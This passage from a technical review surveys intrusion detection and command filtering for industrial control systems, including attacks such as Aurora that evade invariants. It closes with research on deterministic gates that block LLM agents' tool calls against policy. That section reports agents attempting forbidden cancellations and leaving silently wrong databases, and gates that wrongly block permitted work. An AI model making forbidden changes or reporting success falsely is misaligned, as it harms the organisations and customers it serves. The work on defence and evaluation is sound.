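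Carcano attributes both kinds of error to an image that no longer matched the plant. The test is therefore good evidence of how well the image follows the traffic. It cannot show whether an engineer's list of critical states is complete, because the attacks targeted states on the list. The prototype was fast enough, checking 2,000 rules in less than a millisecond and calculating the distances for 2,000 rules in 57 milliseconds.

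### Invariants from the design and from recordings

An invariant is a condition that must hold at all times. Logically, it is the negation of a critical state. For example, "the inlet is never above 70% while the outlet is below 20%" is an invariant. But engineers usually derive invariants from how a plant normally works, so an invariant can fail well before anything dangerous happens.

In the treatment plant, for example, the water tank's controller closes the inlet when the level reaches 0.8 metres. The invariant "if the level is above 0.8 metres, the inlet is closed" should therefore always be true, except during the few seconds the valve takes to move. An attacker who opens the inlet at 0.9 metres breaks this invariant while the water is still 20 centimetres below the rim.

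*Exploiting the Temporal Behavior of State Transitions for Intrusion Detection in ICS/SCADA* (Kabasele Ndonda and Sadre, 2022) compares several detectors of this kind. Adepu and colleagues use invariants, which are rules that must hold at all times. This requires accurate knowledge of the plant, but many plants have grown over the years without anyone updating the documentation. Feng and colleagues (2019) avoid this problem by mining invariants from recordings. Their rules have the form "if A, then B". Some conditions describe how a sensor's reading changes from one moment to the next, which they model with a mixture of bell curves (a tank's level might have one curve for filling, one for draining and one for standing still). Others use the sensor values at which valves and pumps switch. During operation, the detector raises an alert whenever A is true and B is false.

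According to Kabasele Ndonda and Sadre, the mined invariants cause few false alarms but can only reveal attacks that break one of them. In their example, a plant mixes two products in a tank and then empties it through a valve. An attacker who opens the valve while the tank is filling breaks an invariant, because the valve is never open during filling in normal operation. A more careful attacker waits until the tank is empty and then prevents the valve from closing. No invariant fails, even though the valve stays open abnormally long, because the tank is briefly empty with the valve open at the end of every normal batch.

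### Calculating where a grid command leads

In a power grid, the danger of a command depends on equipment far from the switch it operates. Suppose three identical lines together carry 90 megawatts to a city, and each can safely carry 50. If an operator disconnects one, the other two carry 45 each, which is within their limit. If someone then disconnects a second, the last line carries all 90 and overloads. A fixed list of critical states would have to cover every such combination at every level of demand.

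Grid operators can instead calculate the result of a command. A power-flow calculation takes the generation, the demand and the list of connected lines, and solves for the voltages and the flow on every line. Lin and colleagues at the University of Illinois used this calculation in a security monitor that picks a control command out of the network traffic, calculates the grid state that would follow, and reports the command if that state is unsafe. Such a monitor needs current measurements from the whole grid. To block a command, it must also finish the calculation before the breaker moves.

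Kabasele Ndonda and Sadre think detectors based on an explicit specification suit power grids particularly well, because the laws of power flow are well understood. They describe a related system by Menzel and colleagues, which checks a formal model of a distribution grid against physical and safety requirements.

### The Aurora generator test

In the 2007 Aurora test, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a diesel generator by sending opening and closing commands to its circuit breakers in rapid succession (Puys, Roch and Potet, 2016, *Domain Specific Stateful Filtering with Worst-Case Bandwidth*). The test showed that switching commands can destroy a machine through their timing alone.

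The harm comes from reconnecting the generator when it is out of step with the grid. While the breaker is closed, the two turn together. When it opens, the generator loses its load and speeds up. Suppose it reaches 61 hertz while the grid stays at 60. It then gains one full cycle every second, so the angle *δ* between them grows by 360 degrees a second. If both sides have the same voltage *V*, the voltage across the open breaker is

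$$\Delta V = 2V \sin(\delta/2)$$

After a quarter of a second, the angle is 90 degrees and the voltage across the breaker is 1.4 *V*. After half a second, the two voltages are exactly opposed and the voltage across the breaker is 2 *V*. If the breaker closes at that moment, the grid abruptly forces the heavy rotor back into step, which strains the shaft and windings. Closing it half a second later, when the voltages are briefly aligned again, would do far less harm. An attacker who repeats the cycle adds damage each time.

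A critical-state rule about breaker positions would miss this attack, because "open" and "closed" are both normal. The check also needs either the angle or a record of when the breaker last moved. Power engineers already check the angle with a synchronism-check relay, which prevents a breaker from closing unless the voltage, frequency and angle on its two sides nearly match.

### Learning the normal order and timing

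Few actions in a plant have a dedicated relay, so several groups have tried to learn the normal order of events from recordings. In *Sequence-aware Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Caselli, Zambon and Kargl (2015) build a Markov chain from the messages between the control server and the field devices. The chain gives a probability for each step from one event to the next. If "read the level" led to "close the valve" in 90 of 100 cases, that step gets a probability of 0.9. In operation, the detector compares the sequence of messages with these probabilities.

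Kabasele Ndonda and Sadre point out that a model built from a short recording flags small natural deviations as attacks. If the recording is very long, almost every step occurs in it at least once, so the model rules out very little.

Koucham, Mocanu and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Process-Aware Attacks in Sequential Control Systems*, learn explicit rules about valves, motors and sensors instead. They start from templates such as "X never happens", "X always holds" and "X happens only after Y". Each can apply to the whole process or to part of it, for example "between the start of the mixer and the emptying of the tank". A program fills the templates with every combination of the plant's signals and keeps the rules that hold throughout the recordings.

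Many of these rules are true only because nothing ever tested them. "After valve 1 opens, the motor stays on" holds in any recording in which valve 1 never opens. The program discards such rules, along with those that follow from others. Koucham and colleagues tried this on a simulated mixing process with 20 sensors and actuators, controlled by a real industrial controller. For the two main phases, the program found 7,206 and 16,269 valid rules among 407,820 candidates, and filtering reduced them to 719 and 1,908.

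The training recording was 20 minutes long. During a second, 40-minute recording, Koucham and colleagues carried out 15 attacks, such as opening the second ingredient's valve after the mixer had started. The rules detected all 15. The main false alarm came when an operator closed the tank's drain valve by hand, which was allowed. No operator had done so during training, so the program had learned that this valve never closes in that phase.

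An engineer can at least read such a rule, see that it is wrong and switch it off, which is much harder with a probability in a Markov chain. But reading the alerts still takes work, since a single attack could violate as many as 30 rules. The researchers tested detection on one small process, using attacks they designed themselves, and assumed that the sensors reported true values.

Koucham and colleagues consider only the order of events. The detector that Kabasele Ndonda and Sadre developed at UCLouvain in Belgium also considers duration. It records all the plant's values every second and learns in two steps. First, it finds the sensor readings at which valves and pumps switch, such as the levels at which a tank's inlet opens and closes. Then it records how long a sensor's value takes to move from one of these readings to the next, how fast the value changes on the way, and how long each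 valve or pump normally stays in one position.

In operation, the detector raises an alert immediately if a passage never occurred in training. For a familiar passage, it treats the duration and speed as a point, compares that point with the recorded ones, and raises an alert if it is much more isolated than its nearest neighbours. The detector can do this before the passage finishes. If the emptying valve in the mixing plant has stayed open longer than it ever did in training, the alert comes at once, which closes the gap that invariants leave.

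Kabasele Ndonda and Sadre tested this method on recordings from a water treatment testbed with 36 attacks and from a simulated plant with 17. They compared it with the invariants of Feng and colleagues and with an autoregressive detector. The method found attacks missed by detectors that don't use timing. However, it only works for values that keep returning to the same switching points and for equipment whose normal timing appears in the training data.

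The detector might also miss a repeat of Aurora, because a breaker that opens and closes again within half a second can look closed in two consecutive snapshots. To catch this, it would need to receive every switching command with its exact time.

### Enforcing rules at the controller

The detectors above mostly raise alarms, and an attacker who has reached the control network can carry on while someone investigates. *Blocking unsafe behaviors in control systems through static and dynamic policy enforcement* (McLaughlin, 2015) notes that in many control systems, a single password is enough to gain most or all privileges. *CPS: Stateful Policy Enforcement for Control System Device Usage* (McLaughlin, 2013) presents C2, a mechanism that limits what operators and controllers may do with physical equipment even after they have logged in. It checks each operation against a policy that accounts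 for the machine's mechanical limits and what nearby machines are doing.

C2 can refuse an operation, and McLaughlin treats refusal as a possible hazard. If an operator orders a cooling pump to run slightly faster than its permitted maximum and the mechanism simply discards the order, the pump may stay off and let the equipment overheat. Running the pump at the maximum would be much safer. C2 includes measures to keep the denial of a slightly wrong but legitimate operation from causing unsafe behaviour. In tests on six representative control systems, the checks added less than 3.5% overhead and introduced no new unsafe behaviour.

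Puys and colleagues describe a simpler filter, which sits on the network in front of the controllers. In their example, the filter protects an electrical disconnector, a switch that must not move while current flows through it because the resulting arc can injure people and damage equipment. Breaker 1 is on one side of the disconnector, and breakers 2 and 3 are on the other. The disconnector may move only if breaker 1 is open or breakers 2 and 3 are both open. The filter stores the last known position of each breaker and checks this condition whenever a command for the disconnector arrives.

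All commands must pass through the filter to keep its stored positions correct. If it fails, nobody can control the equipment. Puys and colleagues therefore allow only simple conditions on stored values, so that an engineer can calculate the longest delay in advance by multiplying the time for each type of condition by the number of times it appears in the rules. They illustrate the design with the disconnector but report no tests of it.

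Puys and colleagues cite Aurora as a motive, but their filter could not have stopped it because its rules do not use the time between messages. A rule against opening an already open breaker would not have helped, since Aurora alternated between opening and closing. As future work, they mention limiting how often a client may access a variable.

### Blocking a command or raising an alarm

The critical-state idea has been used both to detect dangerous commands and to block them. Carcano's detector works on a copy of the traffic, so the controller has already answered the command by the time the detector raises an alert. *Critical State-Based Filtering System for Securing SCADA Network Protocols* (2013) applies the idea in a firewall. Such a firewall can apply a command to the virtual image first and pass it on only if the resulting state is acceptable. In the steam-pipe example, it would let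 the first command through and drop the second, leaving the inlet at 50% and the pipe intact.

Checking commands before they run helps more when the process is fast. If a tank will overflow in two minutes, an alarm may be enough, provided someone is watching and can close the valve. If a generator will be out of step after half a second, only a check before the command can help. But a firewall can stop only commands, so operators still need an alarm for dangers with other causes, such as a failed pump that lets the reactor's water heat up.

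A false block can be worse than a false alarm. Suppose workers have turned the steam pipe's inlet valve down to 30% open by hand, but the virtual image still shows it at 90%. Steam starts leaking further down the line, and an operator orders the outlet closed. The firewall calculates that this would lead to a critical state and drops the command, so the leak continues.

Even with a perfect image of the plant, a firewall with too crude a rule can block a command that would make the plant safer. If the inlet is at 90% and the outlet at 10%, reducing the inlet to 75% would help but leave the plant in a critical state, so a firewall that refuses every command with a critical result would refuse this one. Carcano's distance cannot distinguish better commands from worse ones here, because it is zero everywhere inside the critical region. The firewall would need an additional rule that always allows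 movement towards the edge of that region.

The operator also needs to know when a command has been blocked. Kabasele Ndonda and Sadre describe a filter by Sicard and colleagues that sits between a controller and its valves and motors, and blocks commands when the plant comes too close to a critical state. The filter does not notify the control server, so the server cannot distinguish a blocked command from a broken valve. Installing such a filter would also require substantial changes to field devices, which often run for years without interruption.

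When the filter designed by Puys and colleagues rejects a command, it also closes the channel the command came from until someone resets it. This stops an attacker from trying again, but after a false block it also locks out a legitimate operator, possibly during an emergency. After a restart, the filter has not yet received the position of any breaker, so it needs a default response to commands. Blocking them would prevent the operator from isolating a faulty line, while allowing them could let a disconnector move under current.

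Engineers can make this choice for each rule. In Puys and colleagues' rule language, each rule is either an assertion, which blocks the command, or a warning, which lets it through and records the violation. The disconnector rule is a reasonable assertion, because an arc forms immediately and the operator can usually open a breaker first and try again. A rule about the outlet of a steam pipe is better suited to a warning if closing that outlet is also the emergency response to a leak.

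## How plant detectors perform on data they were not built for

Designers usually tested the detectors described so far themselves, often on a single plant and with attacks they had planned. A utility that installs such a detector has a different plant and cannot choose the attacks it will face. Several groups have therefore rerun published detectors on unfamiliar attacks and plants. They mostly used public datasets, which are recordings of small or simulated plants with the attack periods labelled.

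### The public recordings

Wolsing (2026), in *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*, describes the main datasets.

| Dataset | Plant | Recording | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore, 51 sensors and actuators | 7 days of normal operation, 4 days with attacks, one reading a second | 36 |
| WADI | Scaled-down water distribution network, 127 measured values | 14 days normal, 2 days with attacks, one reading a second | 14 |
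| HAI | Boiler, turbine and water storage, joined by a power-grid simulator, 79 values | Several days, one reading a second | 50 |
| BATADAL | Simulation of a town's water network, 43 values | A year normal, about 260 days with attacks, one reading an hour | 14 |
| Gas pipeline | Miniature pipeline with a pump, a relief valve and a pressure sensor | 274,628 messages, 22% of them malicious | 35 types, repeated |

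The SWaT attackers sat between the controllers and the control room. One attack forced a tank's inlet valve open until the water rose above its usual maximum of 80 centimetres, and another switched on a backup pump. Each attack ran only once, and some lasted hours. The labels contain errors because some attacks did not work as intended and some recorded start and end times are wrong.

With so few attacks, a designer who adjusts a detector until it finds most of them may have fitted it to those attacks and that plant. Testing on a second dataset would help reveal this, but Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023) found in *SoK* that 509 of the 609 papers they surveyed, all published up to 2021, used only one. Those that used several mostly took them from the same laboratory.

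### Attacks left out of training

Some detectors learn from attacks as well as normal operation. Researchers often test them by shuffling all the messages in a recording, training on about 80% and testing on the rest. Messages from the same attack then end up in both parts, so the test measures how well the detector recognises attacks it was trained on.

Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022), in *A False Sense of Security?*, split the data differently to test three published detectors for the gas pipeline: a random forest (which combines many decision trees), a support vector machine (which draws a boundary between normal and malicious messages) and a neural network. They removed one of the seven categories of attack from the training data, kept it in the test data, and repeated this for each category. A detector that had learned how the pipeline normally behaves should still have flagged most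 of the unfamiliar attacks.

Detection collapsed for several attack categories when they were left out of training. The random forest flagged 97.8% of malicious parameter commands after full training, but only 2.2% when that category was missing. For malicious commands that change a device's state, the neural network's detection rate fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. The clearest exception was the misuse of function codes, the part of a message that specifies the type of operation. The random forest and the neural network still caught nearly all of these attacks, and the support vector machine caught 54%. The proportion of alarms that were correct hardly changed in any of these tests, so that figure would not have revealed the problem.

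Three attacks that reported random pressure values suggest that the detectors had learned the normal range of pressure better than how pressure depends on the pump and the valve. Two of the attacks used values far outside the normal range, such as 6.9 × 10<sup>31</sup>, and the detectors caught these even without training on them. The third mostly used plausible values, such as 7.52, and all three detectors did much worse on it. A simple range check on the message would stop the first two attacks, but detecting the third requires knowing what the pressure should be at that moment, given the state of the pump and the valve.

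The original scores were reproducible, but they don't measure performance on unfamiliar attacks. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *IPAL*, repeated the original test of the same three detectors and got accuracies between 96% and nearly 100%, close to the published figures.

Kus and colleagues tested only three detectors on one dataset. They tried to include more by writing to the researchers behind four other papers, but received only one reply, which was negative. They then rebuilt those detectors from the published descriptions but could not reproduce the reported results. Their findings also don't apply to detectors that train only on normal data, such as the residual tests. These detectors avoid this weakness, but Kus and colleagues note that they generally detect fewer attacks and raise more false alarms.

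### Moving a detector to another plant

Wolsing and colleagues built IPAL, a program that translates messages from different industrial protocols into a common format, so that a detector written for one protocol can run on another. They used it to test published detectors on new recordings.

One of these detectors learns the average time between messages of the same type. In its designers' tests, it caught more than 96% of messages inserted into a recording. On a power grid's traffic, it caught every message in an attack that flooded the network, but none in an attack that altered, inserted and replayed data. The grid's protocol varies the timing of its messages even in normal operation, and the second attack changed few of them.

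A second detector, like the one by Caselli and colleagues, uses a Markov chain to learn the order of messages. It caught 95% of the messages that the timing detector had missed. But it caught none in an attack that changed the values inside Modbus messages but not their order, while the timing detector caught 98% of those. Neither detector is better in general, because each detects only attacks that disturb the feature it measures.

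Wolsing's later comparison covers four detectors that monitor the physical process. One is a neural network that predicts the next readings from recent ones and adds up its errors over time. TABOR learns how long a sensor's value normally rises or falls, and which valve and pump positions go with each movement. PASAD looks for changes in the structure of a sensor's signal. The fourth uses the invariants that Feng and colleagues mine from recordings. The detectors' designers had tested all four on SWaT. Wolsing trained each method from scratch on every dataset, so the comparison measures whether the method transfers, which is easier than transferring a trained model.

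Each cell below gives the percentage of attacks detected, followed by the number of false alarms. The column headings give the length of the test recordings.

| Detector | SWaT (5.2 days) | WADI (2 days) | HAI (4.7 days) | BATADAL (261 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 75%, 36 | 64%, 7 | 26%, 14 | 14%, 1 |
| TABOR | 56%, 27 | 57%, 3 | 46%, 4 | 14%, 2 |
| PASAD | 44%, 14 | 36%, 3 | 16%, 51 | 79%, 32 |
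| Mined invariants | 86%, 185 | 43%, 2 | 50%, 14 | 100%, 865 |

No detector does well on every dataset, and some of the best-looking results are misleading. The mined invariants found every BATADAL attack because they raised an alert almost constantly. TABOR marked large parts of the HAI recording as abnormal, but it seems to have raised only four false alarms because an alarm that lasts for hours counts once. Wolsing made a reasonable effort to tune each detector and thinks more tuning might have improved the results slightly.

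The attacks also differ between datasets. Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026), in *Between Zeros and Ones*, divided SWaT, WADI and HAI into windows of 60 readings and measured how strongly each window showed five patterns: drift, spikes, oscillation, repetition and rapid switching. In HAI, the median spike score was higher during attacks than in normal operation (2.15 against 1.73). In SWaT, it was much lower during attacks (0.03 against 0.22), which fits attacks that freeze a reading. A detector tuned to flag unusually still sensors would do well on SWaT, but its results there would reveal little about how it would perform on HAI.

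Kampourakis and colleagues also trained a random forest on these patterns. On SWaT it scored 85% when it only had to separate attacks from normal operation, but 38% when it also had to name the dominant pattern. They stress that this drop does not mean the detector missed attacks, because naming a pattern is harder and the pattern labels came from their own formula. Still, operators need to know what kind of problem they face, because a valve that slams shut may call for an immediate shutdown, while a slowly drifting sensor may only need recalibration.

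### How scoring changes the ranking

The scores in the last paragraph are F1 scores, a common measure in this field. F1 combines precision, the proportion of alarms that are correct, with recall, the proportion of the attacks that the detector flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Most researchers calculate precision and recall by counting individual readings, so long attacks dominate the result. Suppose a recording contains one attack lasting an hour and nine lasting 100 seconds each. A detector that flags only the long attack has a recall of 80%, although it misses nine of the ten attacks. One that flags only the nine short attacks has a recall of 20%.

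On SWaT, the neural network detected more of the attacks than TABOR (75% versus 56%) but had a lower F1 score (17.5% versus 77.9%) because it missed the longest attack.

Counting whole attacks, as in the table above, has the opposite weakness. One alarm anywhere in an attack that lasts for hours counts as a detection, even if it comes after the damage. The neural network's designers even accepted alarms up to 15 minutes after an attack had ended, although the water tank described earlier could overflow in two minutes. Researchers can report the delay before the first alarm, but Lamberts and colleagues found this measure in only 48 of the 609 papers.

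It is also unclear when an attack ends. The SWaT attack that forced the inlet valve open left the water too high for some time after the label had returned to "normal". An alarm in that period is useful to an operator but counts as false if scored strictly by the label. Wolsing therefore ignored false alarms within 60 seconds of an attack, which helps only if the plant recovers quickly.

According to Lamberts and colleagues, at least a fifth of the papers that report recall give no measure that depends on normal data. A detector that raised alarms constantly would get a perfect score in such a paper.

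### Why a model stops fitting the plant

Even a detector with a fair score can fail later because the plant changes, for example with the seasons. If a detector learned in January how fast a town's water tank drains, it could flag heavy use in July as a leak or an attack. SWaT and WADI are too short to test this. BATADAL's training data cover a simulated year, but most of the detectors did badly on it, which Wolsing suspects was because it has only one reading an hour. These results therefore neither confirm nor rule out a seasonal effect. Smaller changes appear much sooner. Some sensors in SWaT and WADI behaved differently during normal periods of the test recording than they had in training.

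Maintenance causes a different problem, because it can look exactly like an attack. One attack in SWaT switched on the backup pump while the main pump was running. An engineer testing the backup pump might do the same. A detector cannot tell the two apart from the readings alone, so it would also need the maintenance schedule.

Some legitimate operating modes are rare. In a worked example of anomaly detection on SWaT, MathWorks points out that the recording began with an empty tank and that the plant took about five hours to settle. MathWorks excludes this period from training. That makes the model of normal operation more precise, but the detector may raise an alarm whenever the plant restarts. Including the period would avoid those alarms, but an attacker who drained the tank might go unnoticed.

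Gaps in the training data can make a detector useless from the start. On another water testbed, the Markov-chain detector of Wolsing and colleagues raised alerts continuously because its training data lacked one normal sequence of messages. They left these alerts out of their evaluation because the cause was easy to fix, but someone at a working plant would have to find the cause first.

Sensors also wear. *Cybersecurity of Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kayan, Rana and colleagues, 2021) notes that industrial sensors need periodic calibration. Suppose a level sensor drifts by 2 centimetres over six months. Each prediction starts from the last reading, so the drift adds almost nothing to any residual. When a technician recalibrates the sensor, the reading jumps by 2 centimetres. A single-step test with a threshold of 1 centimetre then raises a false alarm, but the cumulative test from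 the earlier example (allowance 0.2, threshold 5) does not if its total was near zero.

### Hand-written rules and physical models

Defenders of hand-written invariants and physical equations can argue that many of these failures come from learning from recorded data. An engineer's rule doesn't depend on which attacks or operating modes were recorded. For instance, the water tank equation holds during a restart as it does in normal operation, because an empty tank fills at the same rate as a half-full one. It also holds in summer, provided the detector has the outflow rate.

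The argument holds for these two causes but is weaker for the others. If the engineer left the backup pump out of the equation, every test of that pump produces a residual. If a worn pump delivers less water than it once did, the flow rate in the equation is wrong until someone corrects it. Recalibrating the sensor causes the same jump whether the prediction came from physics or from data.

There is little direct evidence for testing the reply. Wolsing's comparison contains no hand-written invariants, and the mined ones are a poor substitute because some may be coincidences. The mined invariants raised two false alarms on WADI but about 36 a day on SWaT, so they do not always have the low false-alarm rate that Kabasele Ndonda and Sadre credit them with. The best result for a physical equation is still the tank experiment by Urbina and colleagues, but it came with several false alarms a day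 and covered only the plant they had written the equation for.

Wolsing built four deliberately simple detectors, one of which only checks whether a value leaves the range seen in training. They performed about as well as complex detectors and also worked on other plants. This suggests that complex learned models add little on these datasets. But the recorded attacks may also be easy to detect, in which case the results are little help in judging whether the detectors would catch an attacker who knows the limits and stays within them.

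### Detectors in working plants

Few alarm rates have been published for detectors running in working plants. Lamberts and colleagues report that operators rarely share the data that researchers need. The closest evidence comes from analyses of utility traffic by Hadziosmanovic and colleagues and by Urbina and colleagues, but no operator had to decide whether to act on the resulting alarms.

The same gap exists in research on equipment faults in chemical plants, where designers have mostly relied on simulators. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026), named after the most common simulator, argues that simulators lack the noise and irregular faults of real plants, and uses data from a pilot-scale distillation plant instead. These data are more realistic, but a pilot plant is still smaller than a working one.

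An operator therefore cannot expect a published false-alarm rate to hold at their own plant. It is safer to run the detector on the plant's own data first, without letting it block anything, for long enough to include restarts, maintenance and a change of season. This trial would measure false alarms but would help little in estimating missed attacks, because most plants have no recorded attacks to test against and few operators would stage dangerous ones on running equipment.

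## Checking tool calls against the current state of records and resources

Because a software checker can usually look facts up directly, its simplest design is a gate that runs before each tool call and computes

$$g(\text{tool name},\ \text{arguments},\ \text{database state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow},\ \text{reject}\}$$

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) built and tested gates of this form in *Reason Less, Verify More*. Each gate only reads the database and uses no language model, so the same call in the same state always gets the same decision. If every gate allows the call, the tool runs as usual. If any gate rejects it, the tool does not run, and the agent receives the reason instead of a result and can try something else. If a gate crashes, the call goes through, which avoids extra false blocks but leaves that gate's rule unenforced.

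### One airline cancellation

Reddy and colleagues tested their gates on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, the benchmark of simulated customer service that Sankar and colleagues also used. One language model plays the customer. Another is the agent, which can book, change and cancel reservations in a database. The agent's instructions include the airline's policy, which allows a cancellation only if the customer has not flown any part of the trip and at least one of four grounds applies. In logical notation (¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or"):

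$$\text{allow} = \neg\,\text{flown} \land \big(\text{age} \le 24\,\text{h} \lor \text{airline cancelled} \lor \text{business} \lor (\text{insured} \land \text{reason covered})\big)$$

Suppose a customer wants to cancel an economy booking and says they made it this morning. The agent accepts this and calls the cancellation tool with the reservation number. The tool checks only that the call is well formed and the reservation exists, so it would set the reservation's status to "cancelled". A tool like this is policy-permissive, meaning it carries out any well-formed call, even one that the organisation's rules forbid.

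The gate reads the reservation before the tool can run.

| Condition | What the record contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No part of the trip flown | First flight leaves next week | Met |
| Booked within the last 24 hours | Booked 71 hours ago | Not met |
| Airline cancelled the flight | Flight on schedule | Not met |
| Business class | Economy | Not met |
| Insured, and the reason is covered | No insurance | Not met |

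None of the four grounds applies, so the gate rejects the call. The gate takes the booking time from the record, so the customer's claim about it doesn't affect the result. In one τ²-bench task built around a false claim of this kind, agents with the gates succeeded in all 16 attempts, while agents without them succeeded in at most one of 16.

The insurance condition is harder to check. The database records whether the customer has insurance but not whether they are ill, so a gate has to either rely on what the customer says or leave the reason out of the check.

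### Success with and without the gates

Without gates, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, succeeded in 74 of 250 runs, or 29.6% (50 tasks with five attempts each). In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had returned an error. These silent failures are especially troublesome because the transcript looks like a success, so an operator has no reason to retry the task.

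Reddy and colleagues then added four gates. One checked cancellations, one checked baggage changes, and one stopped the agent from changing the number of passengers. The fourth required the agent to read a record before changing it, which is a rule about the agent's past actions. Success rose to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 points with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 21. With 15 fresh attempts per task, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, with the share of tasks it solved in all five original attempts rising from 8% to 26%.

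If the gates caused this improvement, it should appear mainly in tasks where they rejected something. Success on those 26 tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

The evidence that the gates help a stronger model is weaker. GPT-5.2 went from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same gates, but the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. Reddy and colleagues did not repeat this test. The gates rejected calls in 43 of the 250 runs, so GPT-5.2 probably still attempted forbidden changes, though some of these rejections may have been mistakes.

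It is also unclear how much of the gain came from blocking the call and how much from telling the agent why. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) provides some evidence from the same airline tasks. A gate that blocked calls breaking its rules raised a 235-billion-parameter model's success rate from 39% to 54%. Showing the model the relevant state without blocking any calls raised it to 52%, and a warning that the model could override raised it to 49%. Information alone may therefore account for most of the gain in completed tasks, but only the gate guaranteed that no call breaking its rules took effect. The gate made no difference to a smaller model that rarely attempted such calls.

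### How often each gate was right

Reddy and colleagues audited the four gates they had used and a fifth for basic economy tickets. They counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution did not include the rejected call.

| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% |
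| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% |

The baggage gate almost always blocked a change that the agent was supposed to make. Like the cancellation gate, it was deterministic, but that only made its errors consistent. An average over all five gates would have hidden this, so developers need to audit each gate separately before letting it block anything.

Reddy and colleagues attribute almost the entire 12-point gain in success to the cancellation gate. But removing it from the set of five lowered success by only 2 points. Removing any one of the other four raised success by 3 to 6 points. This was true even of the passenger gate, whose nine rejections were all correct. The cancellation gate is clearly the most accurate of the large gates, but these figures do not establish how much it contributed.

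Correctly rejecting a call does not complete the task. In one task, the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. The gates were written with access to the same 50 tasks used to test them, so a test on new tasks would be more convincing.

### Format checks compared with stricter rules

Sigdel and Baral (March 2026) found in *Guardrails as Infrastructure* that a format check achieves little by itself. They replayed recorded sequences of calls to simulated file, shell and web tools, without a language model. They made some of the calls unsafe, for example by pointing a deletion at a folder outside the project. They then applied five levels of rules, each adding to the one before, in 45 runs per level.

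| Rules | Unsafe calls blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Schema only (types and permitted values) | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Lists of allowed and forbidden tools | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Limits on arguments, retries and cost | 59.7% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Human approval for risky calls | 68.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Schema validation blocked none of the unsafe calls because a call to delete the wrong folder has the same format as a call to delete the right one. The exact zero is still a little odd, since Sigdel and Baral list malformed arguments among their alterations and a schema check should catch those. Calls with malformed arguments apparently did not count as unsafe.

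The table supports the claim that format checks are not enough, but it is weak evidence that reading the current state helps. The large improvement came from rules about arguments, such as keeping file paths inside the project, together with running totals of retries and cost. The argument rules still check only the message. The real fall in completed tasks may also be smaller than the table shows, because a recorded sequence cannot adapt after a rejection as an agent can.

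### Putting the rule inside the tool

One objection to all these gates is that the airline should fix its cancellation tool instead. If the tool refused ineligible cancellations, the gates would be redundant.

The retail tools in τ²-bench enforce more of their own rules. The cancellation tool, for example, checks that the order is still pending and that the reason is valid. If either check fails, it returns an error and changes nothing. When Reddy and colleagues added gates on eight retail tasks, successful runs fell from 40 of 64 to 37. The difference could be chance, and they trace most of it to a bug that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted. Sankar and colleagues found a similar contrast with their own checker, which lowered retail success by 7.9 points but raised airline success by 2.4 and telecom success by 2.5. Reddy and colleagues conclude that developers should skip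 a gate that duplicates the tool's checks, or put the policy into the tool itself.

A rule inside the tool also applies to every caller, including people and other programs. It can check the record and change it in a single database transaction, so nothing can alter the record in between.

The argument is even stronger when agents write database commands themselves. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) points out that agents often generate code for one task and then discard it, along with any rules it contained. In a small test, a language model was given constraints as text and had to write database commands that respected them. In 4 of 60 trials the commands contained no safeguard, and several others contained unfilled placeholders that would have silently corrupted the data. The paper proposes declaring the constraints in the database, which then enforces them whoever writes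 the command.

An organisation cannot always build its rules into the tools its agents use. A travel agency that books through an airline's system cannot rewrite the airline's tools to enforce its own spending limits. Sometimes different callers need different rules, for example when a human supervisor may waive a cancellation rule but an agent may not. A general tool such as a shell has no sensible place for a rule about refunds.

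The tool may also lack the necessary facts. In τ²-bench, the agent must get the customer's explicit "yes" before changing anything, but the tools have no access to the conversation. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found in *NOMOS* that an agent without gates broke a rule in 188 of the 611 changes it made in the retail tasks, most often by not getting confirmation. These violations barely affect the benchmark's success rate, because the final database can be correct even if the customer never agreed. An unchanged success rate after adding gates is therefore not evidence that gates are useless in retail.

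### Turning a written policy into gates

Programmers can write a handful of gates by hand, but a long policy needs many, and someone has to update them. NOMOS has a language model translate the policy document into rules. Each rule specifies which tools it covers and which condition it tests. The model must choose from a fixed list of conditions that programmers have already implemented, such as "the cabin is basic economy". NOMOS runs the translation five times and keeps the rules that a majority of the runs agree on. An ordinary program then enforces them.

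Many of the translated rules were unusable. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past that point. An airline rule required the customer's confirmation even for looking up a flight.

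NOMOS finds such defects by comparing each rule with the tool definitions, which takes milliseconds and needs no language model. It repaired or discarded 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones because of these defects. When Yu and colleagues left the checks out, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

A rule can also run without errors but misstate the policy. The telecom policy allows a payment request only if the customer has an overdue bill, but NOMOS produced a rule that blocked the request if there was one. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying recorded conversations, in which the rule would have rejected 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs. They missed a subtler error in the airline tasks, where the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a ban on all flight changes, although the policy lets these customers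 change their cabin. In an audited sample, at least four rejections were wrong for this reason.

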